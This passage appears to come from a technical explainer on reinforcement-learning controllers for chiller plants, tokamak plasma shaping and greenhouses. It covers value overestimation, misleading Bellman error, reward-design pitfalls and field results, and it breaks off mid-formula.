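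The cooling networks are trained on the power and temperatures that the plant recorded over the next 15 minutes. They don't bootstrap, so one wrong prediction cannot feed into another. The optimizer's curse can still affect them, because the controller searches for the lowest prediction.

### Settings the old controller never tried

Suppose a chiller ran at 44°F in every logged record, and the plant always drew 200 kilowatts. One network predicts that each extra degree lowers the draw by 5 kilowatts, and another predicts that it raises the draw by 5. Both match every record exactly, but at 48°F they predict 180 and 220 kilowatts. A controller using the first network would choose 48°F, even though the logs contain no data at that temperature to test the prediction.

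The real logs had this problem because the team had less than a year of records from the old controller, whose fixed rules repeated many of the same settings. The first networks predicted energy use mostly from the weather and load, and the proposed command had little effect on their predictions. Their average error was low because the command had hardly varied in the data, but they were nearly useless for choosing between commands.

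The team fixed this partly by limiting each group of predictions to inputs that engineers considered relevant. Some of the learned relationships were still wrong, such as the effect of running more condenser pumps. The team then trained only on data from the learned controller, which had tried more varied settings, even though the old controller had supplied about ten times as many records. A live plant produces only about 300 records a day, so this kind of data accumulates slowly.

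### Second opinions and pessimism

One way to reduce overestimation is to choose the action with one critic and estimate its value with another. If their errors are independent, choosing the action with the first critic does not bias the second's estimate upward. Van Hasselt and colleagues used an older copy of the same network as the second critic, which reduced the bias and raised scores in several games. But the two copies share many errors, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the method as a partial fix.

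Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger found that the copies were too alike to help much when a separate actor changes slowly. Their algorithm, TD3, trains a pair of critics and uses the lower value:

target = r + γ · min(Q₁, Q₂)

For a fixed action, if two critics' estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of one unit, the lower estimate is 0.56 units too low on average. This bias is considered acceptable because the policy avoids underrated actions, so the error tends not to spread through later targets. However, the policy may also avoid a good action that both critics underrate.

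Taking a minimum allows only coarse adjustment, because an engineer can use two critics or three but nothing in between. *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (Kuznetsov, Shvechikov and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that gives finer control. Each critic predicts a spread of possible returns as a list of numbers. The method pools the lists, drops the highest numbers and averages the rest. Suppose one critic predicts 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, and another predicts 8, 9, 10, 11 and 22. The average of all ten numbers is 11. Dropping the highest lowers it to 9.8, and dropping the top two lowers it to 9.5.

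The standard version has five critics with 25 numbers each and typically drops about 8 percent of them. On the simulated HalfCheetah it scored 18,090, compared with 15,120 for TD3. However, the researchers chose how many numbers to drop separately for each task, and *Automating Control of Overestimation Bias for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that results are sensitive to this choice. Finding the best number for a chiller plant by trial would take months of operation. *Moderate Actor-Critic Methods* (2025) proposes another training target to reduce the bias.

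The cooling controller uses the disagreement between its ten networks, measured as the standard deviation of their predictions. It adds this to the mean prediction in normal operation and subtracts it when exploring. The numbers below are invented.

| Power in kilowatts | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean prediction | 190 | 196 |
| Standard deviation between networks | 15 | 3 |
| Score in normal operation | 205 | 199 |
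| Score when exploring | 175 | 193 |

The controller would normally choose B, whose prediction is slightly worse but more certain, and would favour A when exploring. It also requires uncertain temperature predictions to stay further from their limits. This protects the plant only if the networks' predictions differ where they are wrong. Ten networks that all fail to account for the chiller setting can make nearly the same false prediction.

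Smith and Winkler recommend moving each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. If the true differences between settings have the same standard deviation as the prediction errors, the estimate should move halfway, so a prediction of 192 kilowatts becomes 196 when 200 was expected. Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities for this calculation would come from. Plant operators could at least estimate them by storing old predictions with the corresponding meter readings.

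### Predictions against the meter

The simplest test of a value estimate compares it with the return that follows. This is easy to do on a large scale in a simulator. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger compared the critic's average value over 10,000 states with the returns from 1,000 runs. On a real plant, the horizon limits the number of separate checks. A 15-minute prediction can be checked nearly 300 times a day, although neighbouring checks overlap. An 8.3-hour horizon allows only about three separate checks a day.

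The comparison should use commands that the controller chose, because the optimizer's curse affects the predictions for those commands. A few randomly chosen commands are useful for contrast. If predictions are right on average for the random commands but too low for the controller's choices, the search is causing the bias.

Averages can also hide errors that cancel. A model that predicts 10 kilowatts too little in mild weather and 10 too much in hot weather can have an average error of zero. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues sorted their energy savings by outdoor conditions and load, and engineers can sort prediction errors the same way. They should also sort them by date, because chillers lose efficiency over months as dirt and scale build up, then recover at once when someone cleans them, and thermometers drift until someone recalibrates them. During training, a critic's estimates can also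 lag behind a changing reward.

The controller depends on predicted differences between commands, so these need to be tested separately. A good match on average power is not enough, because even the networks that ignored the command achieved one.

### Known physics as a test

The team wrote such tests with cooling engineers. They took a record from the plant, changed one setting, and compared the predicted change in energy use with the expected one. In one test they moved the chiller temperature half a degree up or down from 42°F, and in another they changed the number of chillers. In the plant's records, two chillers used more energy than one at a load of about 200 tons (700 kilowatts of heat) but less at 800 tons, so a model that always predicted lower energy use with fewer chillers would fail.

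The team settled on a few dozen relationships to test and combined the errors into one score, which became the main basis for deciding whether to deploy a new model. They accepted that choosing inputs by this score sometimes made ordinary prediction error worse. The tests exposed a fault that the usual measure had missed, but the trial doesn't show how much they contributed to the savings. Comparing two versions of the model on a live plant would have taken too long.

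Textbook physics supplies more tests. Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*, built a simulator from equations that they checked against a real plant. The power of a pump or fan rises with the cube of its speed:

W = c · (speed)³

Fan power varies with the cube of speed, so a fan that slows to 80 percent of its speed should use 51 percent of the power. Evaporation can't cool water below the wet-bulb temperature, which is what a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth would read, so a model that predicts colder water from a cooling tower is wrong. Total energy is harder to test against physical laws, because a faster tower fan uses more power while the chillers use less, and the balance depends on the weather and load.

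These tests cover only the relationships that someone thought to include, and the team's tests changed one setting at a time. The controller can change all the settings together, and a model that handles each one correctly may still get a combination wrong.

### Small Bellman error, large value error

Critics that bootstrap come with a built-in measure of consistency, the Bellman error. It is the difference between the value that the critic predicts now and the reward plus the discounted value that it predicts one step later:

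Bellman error = Q(s, a) − E[r + γQ(s′, a′)]

The value error is the difference between the critic's prediction and the true expected return. If the Bellman error is zero for every state and action, the value error is zero too, but Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) show in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* that a small Bellman error does not mean the critic is accurate.

The two are related by

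Bellman error = value error now − γ · (expected value error at the next step)

so errors in the same direction cancel. With γ = 0.99, a critic that is 100 points too high everywhere has a Bellman error of 100 − 99 = 1. A critic whose errors are randomly plus or minus 1 has a Bellman error of the same average size, though it is a hundred times more accurate. In general, an average Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere from 0.5 to 100.

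Missing data makes Bellman error an even less reliable measure of a critic's accuracy. Suppose every reward is zero, so every true value is zero, and the log holds a single step with no record of what followed. With a discount factor of 0.99, a critic that values the recorded step at 99 and the next step at 100 has a Bellman error of 99 − 0.99 · 100 = 0 on the log, even though its value for the recorded step is 99 too high.

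The researchers tested this on five simulated robots. They recorded a noisy version of an expert policy and trained networks on the recordings to predict the expert's returns. One method minimised the Bellman error directly, and the other, fitted Q-evaluation, repeatedly trained a network towards targets from a frozen copy of itself. The table shows results for the noisiest data, in which half the actions were random. It gives the Bellman error as a mean square and the value error as a percentage of the average true value.

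| Robot | Bellman error, direct | Bellman error, fitted | Value error, direct | Value error, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.09 | 144 | 50% | 25% |
| Hopper | 0.23 | 170 | 63% | 22% |
| Walker2d | 0.26 | 35 | 43% | 21% |
| Ant | 0.35 | 343 | 56% | 30% |
| Humanoid | 0.07 | 484 | 63% | 10% |

On every robot, the network with the far smaller Bellman error was at least 1.8 times less accurate. Among networks trained by the same method, a lower Bellman error went with a lower value error on data from the policy itself. But Bellman error can't show which of two methods gave the better critic, or whether a critic trained on another controller's logs is any good. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns more generally that these algorithms can settle on a poor policy without any diagnostic sign.

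### Judging a new controller from old logs

Fitted Q-evaluation is a form of off-policy evaluation, which uses records of one policy to estimate how well another would perform. This would appeal to a plant operator who wants to assess a new controller before it runs the equipment. The method has to generalise from recorded actions to unrecorded ones, and its accuracy can change abruptly. On the Hopper, its value error rose from 7 to 40 percent when the share of random actions in the records rose from 30 to 40 percent, then fell to 22 percent when the share reached 50 percent. An engineer with only the logs could not have detected the jump, because measuring the error requires the true returns.

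Importance weighting can also correct for differences in how the new policy and the old controller choose actions, if each recorded run's weight is the new policy's probability of taking the run's actions divided by the old controller's. If the old controller took the action the new policy would take half the time, a ten-step run in which every action matches has a weight of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and only about one run in 1,024 matches. If the old controller followed fixed rules and never took that action, no run matches, so weighting cannot correct for the difference.

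*LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling in data centres, plans a stage of testing in "shadow mode", in which the new controller reads live sensors and logs its decisions while the old one runs the plant. Such testing can reveal software faults, forbidden commands and bad predictions for the old controller's settings. It can't test the predictions for the new controller's choices where these differ from the old one's, because the plant never carries them out. The plan therefore continues with supervised control of a small, non-critical part of the plant.

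### Field results from 2025 and 2026

Trials in real buildings are still rare. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite a review in which only 11 percent of studies of reinforcement learning for buildings included one. In the Indiana house, Mulayim and colleagues measured a 20.9 percent saving in heating energy over constant temperature settings, with a 95 percent interval from 2.6 to 38.3 percent. A conventional planning controller saved 18.1 percent, with an interval from 4.4 to 30.9 percent, so the trial does not show that either was better. On a cold day, the learned controller also kept the house colder than the occupants wanted.

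*Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a 2025 report that a controller trained on logs achieved savings of 14 to 21 percent in a working data centre. It also notes that critics had faulted Google's earlier figure of 40 percent for lacking peer review and reproducibility. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds that evidence from deployment has lagged behind the algorithms. It reports that performance in the field has deteriorated as conditions changed, and that simplified assumptions about load inflate simulated results.

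Even a measured saving can be wrong if the measurement covers too little. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, point out that a room kept cooler in winter draws heat from its neighbours, whose heating then works harder. Of 80 papers on field trials in commercial buildings, 46 did not control the whole building, and none of those explicitly accounted for this heat when reporting savings. With slowly changing energy prices, the overestimate relative to the true saving is

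(heat flow per degree to other rooms) / (heat flow per degree to the outdoors)

In a simulated example, the controlled quarter of a building lost twice as much heat per degree through its inner walls as through its outer ones. That quarter's heating bill fell by 18 percent, or $1.83 over five days, but the rest of the building cost $1.21 more to heat, so the whole building saved $0.62, or 1.5 percent.

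The chiller trials controlled the cooling supply for whole buildings, so heat moving between rooms would not distort their results in this way. But their reward counted only the plant's energy and left out the electricity used by the fans that blow air over the chilled pipes inside the buildings. If warmer water made those fans run harder, the extra electricity would not have lowered the reward, so even an accurate value estimate would have favoured the warmer water.

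## Plasma control in tokamaks, where the parts interact

The cooling controller sends a command every five minutes, and a bad one wastes some electricity. A fusion controller may send 10,000 commands a second to a plasma that can become unstable within milliseconds. Its reward, critic, simulator and sensors also interact closely, so a change to one can cause an error that seems to come from another.

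### What the coils have to do

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped vessel in which magnetic fields hold a plasma, a very hot, electrically charged gas, away from the walls so that atomic nuclei can fuse. The magnetic controller sets the voltages on coils to keep the plasma's current, position and shape close to their targets. A tall plasma holds its heat better than a round one, but a small shift up or down grows exponentially unless the coils correct it. If they fail, the plasma can hit the wall and collapse, which physicists call a disruption. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 38 percent of 251 recent discharges, or runs, on a Chinese machine ended in disruption. Loss of vertical control caused 77 percent of those disruptions.

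The edge of the plasma is the outermost magnetic surface that closes on itself. In a limited plasma, this surface touches the wall. In a diverted plasma, the coils create an X-point, where this surface crosses itself, and escaping heat flows from there to a part of the wall built to withstand it.

*Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici et al., 2022) describes policies trained in a simulator to command all the control coils of TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne. According to Felici (2022), this was the first use of reinforcement learning for feedback control on a tokamak. The policies received 92 measurements, mostly from wire loops and magnetic probes around the vessel, and set 19 voltages. On the real machine, they produced elongated plasmas, "snowflakes" with two X-points close together, and "droplets", two separate plasmas in the vessel. EPFL,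 the Swiss institute that runs TCV, developed the method jointly with DeepMind (EPFL, 2022).

### A reward for the worst error

A tokamak reward has to combine several aims, such as the right current, shape and X-point position. Each gets a score between 0 and 1. With a plain average, a policy could neglect one aim and make up for it on the others. Tracey and colleagues therefore combined the scores with a smooth minimum, and three of the later studies described here did the same:

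R = Σ rₖ e^(αrₖ) / Σ e^(αrₖ)

The sharpness α is negative, so low scores get the most weight. Suppose the current scores 0.9 and the shape scores 0.3, with α = −5. The weights are e^(−4.5) = 0.011 and e^(−1.5) = 0.223, so the shape counts for 95 percent of the total and the reward is 0.33. A plain average of the two scores would be 0.6. Raising the shape score to 0.4 lifts the reward to 0.44.

With this formula, raising the current score from 0.9 to 1 slightly lowers the reward, from 0.328 to 0.321, because higher scores get less weight. This happens whenever a score is more than 1/|α|, here 0.2, above the combined reward. If the coils cannot lift the shape score above 0.3, the reward is highest when the current score is only 0.56, so a policy would gain up to 0.035 by controlling the current less well. Improving the worst score would raise the reward much more, so the problem matters mainly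 when one of the aims cannot be met. A true minimum would avoid it, but would give no credit for improving any score except the lowest.

### Strict rewards and learnable rewards

Tracey and colleagues also varied how strictly the reward scores each error. An error at or below the "good" setting scores 1, and an error equal to the "bad" setting scores 0.1. The standard values from 2022 were 0.5 cm for "good" and 5 cm for "bad", and the strict values were 0 and 2.5 cm.

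| Error | Standard score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 cm | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 cm | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 1 cm | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| 4 cm | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 5 cm | 0.10 | 0.006 |

The standard reward does not increase when a policy reduces an error of 0.5 cm. The strict reward barely increases when the error falls from 5 cm to 4 cm, so a policy that starts far from the target gets little information about which actions would bring it closer.

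Both effects appeared in simulation. When the task was to hold a simple shape that the plasma already had, the strict reward cut the average shape error from 0.57 to 0.20 cm. For the harder task of forming a snowflake and then bringing its two X-points together, the researchers made only the X-point score strict. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| Training for the snowflake | Shape error | X-point error | Current error |
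|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward | 1.12 cm | 0.67 cm | 0.85% |
| Standard reward, trained for longer | 0.72 cm | 0.54 cm | 0.50% |
| Standard reward, then strict | 0.85 cm | 0.29 cm | 0.72% |
| Strict reward from the start | 4.54 cm | 1.20 cm | 6.14% |

Policies trained with the strict reward from the start usually failed to bring the second X-point into place. The smooth minimum made this worse because the near-zero X-point score dominated the reward and hid improvements to the boundary that might have helped a policy find the X-point. Results varied widely between runs, and Tracey and colleagues note that a strict reward can succeed if exploration happens to go well.

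Training in two stages cut the X-point error by 57 percent, but part of that came from the extra training. The reduction was 47 percent relative to the policy that trained for longer on the standard reward, which is a fairer comparison. The two-stage policy controlled the current and shape slightly less accurately than that policy, but the differences were not statistically significant.

### A critic that lags behind the reward

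Tracey and colleagues tested a reward that tightened gradually, which might combine the advantages of both settings. On the simple shape, they moved "bad" from 10 cm to 2.5 cm over the first 60 percent of training. The final error was 0.49 cm, not significantly better than the standard reward's 0.57 cm and much worse than the 0.20 cm from a reward that was strict throughout.

They attribute this to the critic adapting too slowly to the changing reward. A plasma held with an error of 1 cm scores 0.85 per step at the start of the schedule and 0.47 at the end. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same behaviour is worth about 85 points under the first reward and 47 under the last. The store of past experience kept the scores as first recorded, so the critic learned from both old and new ones. Behaviour that the policy had tried only early on would keep its higher scores and could look better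 than more accurate behaviour it had tried recently.

This is the researchers' hypothesis, and they did not measure the critic's error. The reward stayed fixed for the last 40 percent of training, which gave the critic time to adjust, and the researchers suggest that the policy was exploring less by then. The two-stage snowflake training also changed the reward, but only once, and it worked. Comparing the critic's predictions with returns recalculated under the latest reward would test the explanation directly.

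### Better in simulation, worse on TCV

Tracey and colleagues then ran the shape-holding controllers on TCV for one second each. The numbers are root-mean-square distances, in centimetres, between the actual and intended plasma boundary.

| Controller | In simulation | On TCV |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier controller | 0.688 | 1.209 |
| Updated training, standard reward | 0.350 | 0.698 |
| Updated training, strict reward | 0.178 | 0.863 |

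The strict reward halved the error in simulation but increased it by 24 percent on the machine. The researchers suggest that the plasma's electrical resistance was close to the edge of the range used in training, and that the more precise policy was less robust to this. The error began low and grew during the discharge, which is consistent with a small mismatch accumulating in the coil currents. But each controller was tested in only one discharge, so ordinary variation between shots could also explain the difference. Running both policies in the simulator at that resistance would be an easy test of the researchers' explanation.

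The strict reward ranked shapes correctly both in the simulator and on TCV, because a smaller boundary error is better in both. If the explanation is right, the reward's fault was pushing the policy towards accuracy that depended on details of the simulator.

The snowflake discharge had a more serious problem. The policy trained in two stages brought the X-points from 34 cm apart to 6.7 cm, but vertical oscillations grew and the plasma disrupted 0.58 seconds after the policy took over. While the plasma was under control, the X-point error averaged 1.74 cm, compared with 3.66 cm in an earlier discharge. (The paper reports a 59.7 percent improvement, but the reduction from 3.66 to 1.74 cm is 52 percent.) This average does not reflect the loss of control that ended the discharge.

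### The current that stays slightly wrong

The 2022 policies also had a persistent error in the plasma current. They had no memory, so the same readings always produced the same command, no matter how long an error had lasted.

Suppose a policy applies 1 volt when the current is on target and adds 0.1 volts for each kiloampere below target. If this plasma needs 1.2 volts, the current settles 2 kiloamperes low, because the policy adds the other 0.2 volts only when the error is that large. Adding 0.4 volts per kiloampere instead would reduce the error to 0.5 kiloamperes, but it would also amplify sensor noise. Conventional controllers solve this by adding up the error over time. The sum and the voltage keep growing until the error is gone.

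Tracey and colleagues gave the policy the average error since the start of the run as an extra input:

average error at time t = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₜ) / t

The researchers chose the average over the sum because it keeps the input within a manageable range. In simulation, it greatly reduced the error in the current but slightly increased shape errors. In the simple example, an average cannot completely remove the error, because it stops growing when the error is constant. Averaging also filters out noise, so the policy can respond more strongly to the averaged error. A network with memory could learn to do the same sum, but the researchers thought it more likely to adapt to quirks of the simulator, as the walking policies with memory did when they trained on a single simulated body.

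Xing and colleagues tested a true sum on the vertical position of the EXL-50U plasma. In simulation, adding it to the learned controller cut the error score from 14.1 to 3.1 and raised the typical coil voltage from 24 to 30 volts. The score gives more weight to late errors. A conventional controller scored 6.7 and typically used 36 volts.

Their reward for each step is the amount by which the plasma's distance z from the target has fallen. Like the potential-based shaping of driving rewards, this nearly cancels over a run. With a discount factor γ, the return over T steps is

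z₀ − (1 − γ) · (z₁ + γz₂ + … + γ^(T−2) z_(T−1)) − γ^(T−1) z_T

Without discounting, the middle term vanishes, so a plasma that swung widely and came back would score the same as one that stayed still. Discounting puts a small penalty on the distance at every step, so the discount factor also determines how strongly this reward favors a steady plasma.

On the real machine, the learned controller ran in more than ten discharges. In seven of them, the team compared its first 100 milliseconds with the preceding 100 under the conventional controller. Both typically kept the plasma within an average of 1 to 5 millimetres of the target, and the learned controller used less voltage in all seven. In one discharge, the learned controller kept running while the plasma current fell. This changed the plant but not the policy, and the oscillations grew.

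### Raw measurements or a reconstructed shape

No sensor measures the plasma's boundary directly. The standard shape controller at DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego, first reconstructs it:

1. Software searches for a distribution of pressure and current that balances the magnetic forces and best fits the measurements.
2. It calculates the boundary and X-points from that solution.
3. It compares them with the target at chosen points.
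4. Feedback rules turn the differences into coil commands.

The policies on TCV skipped all four steps and mapped measurements directly to voltages. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) trained policies to do the same at DIII-D. During training, their simulator supplied the true boundary to both the reward function and the critic, while the policy received only noisy magnetic readings. Policies learned about twice as fast and earned more reward when the critic had the true boundary.

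The first controllers held the plasma's centre in place, but their shape errors grew when strong heating raised the pressure. In one discharge, the outer boundary moved much closer to the wall. These controllers had trained on simulated plasmas that cooled during each run, so most of their training was at low pressure. The second group trained in simulations where the pressure stayed constant within each run but varied widely between runs. This change to the simulations made the new controllers perform about equally well at every pressure tested.

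Over 11 discharges with the second group, the boundary was usually within 1.2 cm of the target on average, but the X-point was still typically about 4 cm off vertically. The reward did penalise such errors, giving an X-point error of 4 cm a score of only 0.37. Subbotin and colleagues attribute the error to the distribution of current near the plasma's edge, which they did not control in training.

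Skipping the reconstruction makes a controller simpler and faster, but removes an estimate that engineers could have checked separately. In *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets*, Sorokin, Stokolesov and colleagues (2026) partly restored this estimate by adding an output to the policy network that predicts the difference between the actual and intended boundary at eight points. They trained this output using the true difference from the simulator.

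They also trained the policy to handle broken sensors by switching off a random 30 percent of the magnetic sensors in each training run. At DIII-D, 33 of the 114 were out of use. With those sensors missing in simulation, the policy's average shape error was 4.1 cm. A policy trained for that specific set of failures had an error of 3.4 cm, and one trained with only 10 percent of sensors missing had an error of 5.4 cm. Training with half the sensors missing gave a slightly lower average error, 3.9 cm, but that policy lost the X-point on some shapes.

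The next table shows errors for one discharge, in which the plasma had to hold a fixed shape. Both controllers ran in an independent simulator that played no part in training the policy or computing its reward.

| Controller and setting | Shape error | X-point error |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, training simulator | 4.02 cm | 1.03 cm |
| Learned, independent simulator | 4.50 cm | 2.76 cm |
| Reconstruction-based, independent simulator | 1.87 cm | 1.04 cm |
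| Learned, on DIII-D | 3.41 cm | 6.91 cm |

With working sensors, the controller using reconstruction was clearly more accurate. Sorokin and colleagues attribute this to engineers having tuned it for this operating point. The comparison did not test that controller with missing sensors.

The X-point error of 6.91 cm appeared only on the real machine. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that DIII-D's raw readings contain a systematic offset, which engineers have calibrated the reconstruction software to correct for. The offset would cause errors in a policy trained on simulated readings without it. This is plausible, but in a second discharge with the plasma 2.5 cm further in, the X-point error was 2.80 cm on the machine and 2.50 cm in the independent simulator. To explain both results, an offset would have to matter much more at one position than at the other.

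The network's extra output might have shown whether the policy estimated the X-point's position wrongly or estimated it correctly and failed to correct it, but the test of that output was too lenient. In the discharge with the large error, the network's eight predicted points lay on average 1.4 cm from the reconstructed boundary. The researchers measured the distance to the nearest part of the boundary, so a predicted X-point could be several centimetres out of place along the curve and still have a small measured error. Comparing the predicted X-point with the reconstructed one would distinguish the two cases, but the reconstruction would still be the only reference, and it depends on the same magnetic sensors.

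### A bonus for leaving the wall

All these controllers took over a plasma that already had roughly the right form. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (Adishchev, Nurgaliev and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller trained in simulation for an earlier and harder phase on EAST, a tokamak in China. The controller starts with a small round plasma touching the inner wall, raises its current and density, and turns it into a diverted plasma with two X-points. It is for planning discharges, and its designers do not consider it accurate enough for real-time use.

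It is difficult for a policy to discover by trial and error how to move the plasma from the limited to the diverted state. The policy can collect a fairly good reward by holding the plasma against the wall, and it has to control the plasma for a few hundred steps before a lasting transition is possible. Tracey and colleagues had the same problem on TCV, where training stalled for days at about 80 percent of the maximum reward. They solved it by starting some simulated runs partway through the task, which cut training from about 40 hours to 10 and left the reward unchanged. A discharge on the real machine showed no side effects.

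Adishchev and colleagues changed the reward so that each step in the diverted phase earns 1 extra point on top of a smooth minimum, which never exceeds 1. The controller learned to make the transition, but it stretched the plasma much taller than the target around that moment. Almost every version they trained did this, whatever the settings or random starting point.

The bonus makes stretching the plasma worthwhile. Suppose stretching lowers the rest of the reward from 0.8 to 0.4 for 50 steps but brings the transition forward from step 90 to step 50. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, the controller loses 15.8 points for the poor shape and gains 20.0 from the earlier bonus. The timing of the transition also suggests that the bonus is responsible. The bonus is available only above 100 kiloamperes, and in all three discharges that the study describes in detail, the X-points formed when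 the current reached about that level, although the final targets ranged from 217 to 323 kiloamperes.

Adishchev and colleagues argue that the policy was finding a smoother and more stable transition, which may require a special shape. Both explanations could be true. Adishchev's team designed the bonus to allow brief departures from the other targets, so the behaviour is reward hacking only if operators care about the shape during those departures. Training with a smaller bonus, or with Tracey and colleagues' method and no bonus, would show whether the tall shape is necessary.

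### What 86 percent counts

The team tested the finished controller on 1,024 combinations of targets, spread evenly over the permitted ranges. It ran each one once.

| Target current | Formed a diverted plasma | Held it for 0.5 s | Held it to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200–250 kA | 100% | 85% | 73% |
| 250–300 kA | 98% | 84% | 74% |
| 300–350 kA | 59% | 33% | 28% |
| All | 86% | 67% | 58% |

The study's 86 percent success rate counts every run that reached the diverted state at all. For an operator who needs the plasma to last, the 58 percent figure is more relevant. Most failures combined a high current with a small plasma. The team believes that no controller could meet such targets without external heating. The test does not show whether the targets were impossible or the policy was badly trained. Running a different controller on the failed cases would help, because any success would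 prove that the target was feasible.

The reward was also lenient. An X-point error of 30 cm scores 0.5 on the X-point component, and the typical error of 8 cm scores 0.93, whereas the DIII-D reward gives 8 cm a score of 0.1. Lenient scoring suits a task where the policy must first find the X-points, but it gives the policy little incentive to place them precisely. Adishchev and colleagues suggest longer training and tighter margins. Given the snowflake results, tightening the margins in a second stage seems safer than doing so from the start.

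The reward did not score the safety factor, which is the number of times a magnetic field line travels the long way around the torus for each turn the short way. Low values make a plasma prone to instabilities. The simulation stopped if the value at the edge fell below 2, but it stayed above 5. The value at the centre settled at 0.5 to 0.6 in all three detailed discharges. Central values below 1 usually cause repeated collapses of the core temperature, which tend to push the safety factor back up, so a real plasma might not behave as the simulated one did. The policy received the central value as an input, but neither the reward nor the stopping rules depended on it, which is the missing-outcome fault from the checks on driving rewards.

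### Changed physics and biased readings

Choi, Nam and Seo (2026), in *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, tested how well a policy performs when the simulated plasma changes. The policy adjusts the current, the heating power and the plasma's height to control the stored heat and edge safety factor of a plasma the size of the one planned for ITER, the large international tokamak. The researchers trained it with one model of heat transport, then tested it with two others while also changing the density and the share of heating power absorbed. The typical error was 3.2 percent on the original model and 5.3 and 4.3 percent on the new ones. The results are encouraging, although they come from a single training run and the alternative models are still simulations.

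They also added a false offset to the stored-energy reading. The target was 270 megajoules. When the reading was 50 megajoules too high, the policy reduced the heating until the reading returned to 273, so the true energy was 223. When the reading was 50 too low, the true energy rose to 318. The paper calls this response appropriate, and it does show that the policy reacts to measurements instead of replaying memorised commands. But the plasma ended up about 18 percent away from the intended energy, just as the heater with the faulty thermometer left the room at 17 degrees. With the reading 50 too high, the energy part of the reward would be 0.98 if calculated from the reading and 0.67 if calculated from the true energy. Tolerance of changed physics is therefore separate from tolerance of a biased sensor, because feedback can only correct errors that the measurement reveals.

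Some misses came from the reward's scaling. Of 100 pairs of targets on the original model, the policy missed 15, usually because the safety factor was more than 5 percent off. In most of these runs, the current and heating were already at their limits, so the policy could not reach both targets. The reward multiplies a score for energy by a score for the safety factor. With an energy target of 400 megajoules and a safety factor target of 3.0, a 5 percent error in energy lowers the reward by 15 percent, while the same error in the safety factor lowers it by 11 percent, so the policy kept the energy accurate. An operator might or might not make the same choice, depending on the discharge.

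Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, set out to control how fast the plasma rotates at each distance from its centre. Existing physics simulators predict this poorly, so they instead trained 25 neural networks on about 18,000 past DIII-D discharges and used those as the simulator. Each practice run used one of the 25, which kept a policy from relying on the mistakes of any single network.

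The past data came from smooth profiles that software fitted after each discharge, but the controller receives a much noisier estimate during a live discharge. The team tried to train the networks on the noisy estimates, but the networks did not learn well, so they added a little random noise to the policy's inputs instead. In simulation, the policy tracked its targets closely. On the real machine, it responded to changes in the target with sensible adjustments to heating and gas, but the rotation was consistently off target.

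Sonker and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the noisy estimates. The policy's lack of memory may have contributed, since it received the present error but no sum or average of past errors, and such policies tend to leave a constant offset. The heating equipment also malfunctioned during the session, and the published result covers one discharge, so the relative importance of these causes is unknown.

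## A component-by-component audit of a greenhouse controller

A greenhouse controller, like a plasma controller, affects several linked quantities at once. Opening the vents dries the air but also lets out heat and the carbon dioxide that growers add to speed up photosynthesis. A rise in a learned controller's total score does not show which of these effects the controller exploited. In *Calibration-First Reward-Component Auditing for Reinforcement Learning Control in Smart Greenhouses*, Bie, Xu and Wang (2026) recorded named scores alongside the total and compared them with data from real greenhouses.

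### One score for six controls

The study uses GreenLight-Gym, a simulated tomato greenhouse with six controls: heating, carbon dioxide, vents, lamps, a thermal screen that keeps heat in and a blackout screen. Van Laatum, van Henten and Boersma (2024), in *GreenLight-Gym*, give its standard, or native, reward:

reward = fruit revenue − cost of heating, carbon dioxide and lamps − climate penalties

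The penalties apply when temperature, humidity or carbon dioxide leaves its permitted range. Moving the screens and vents costs nothing.

Controllers that behave very differently can earn the same total reward. Suppose one controller spends €0.40 more on lighting and grows €0.50 more fruit, while another saves €0.10 on heating, so both gain €0.10. If the price of electricity doubles, the first loses €0.30 and the second still gains €0.10. Van Laatum and colleagues also warn that a reward based purely on profit can favour harmful conditions if the simulator doesn't model the harm, such as the effect of extreme humidity on the crop.

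### The seven components

Bie and colleagues kept the native reward and added seven component scores, all with equal weight:

r = 0.7 · native reward + 0.3 · sum of the seven components

| Component | What it rewards or penalises at each 15-minute step |
|---|---|
| Temperature comfort | Rewards air close to the target temperature |
| Temperature direction | Rewards venting when the air is over 1.5 degrees too warm, and heating when it is over 1.5 degrees too cold |
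| Carbon dioxide direction | Rewards dosing in daylight with the vents mostly closed and the level below 800 parts per million |
| Humidity | Rewards air that is neither too humid nor too dry, and venting when it is too humid |
| Light | Rewards lamps on dull days and penalises them at night |
| Screen | Rewards shade in strong sun and insulation at night |
| Actuation proxy | Penalises heating, carbon dioxide and lamps, with an adjustment for the weather |

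The native reward was kept as a single number, so the components do not show how much of it came from fruit and how much from saving energy. The actuation proxy also penalizes heating, carbon dioxide and lamps a second time, which is the kind of redundancy that Knox and colleagues' checks for driving rewards are designed to detect.

Adding the components to the training reward changes the task as well as the record of it. They are shaping rewards without the cancellation that leaves the best policy alone, and their published formulas contain a loophole. Temperature comfort earns

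0.1 · max(0, 1 − |T − target| / 5)

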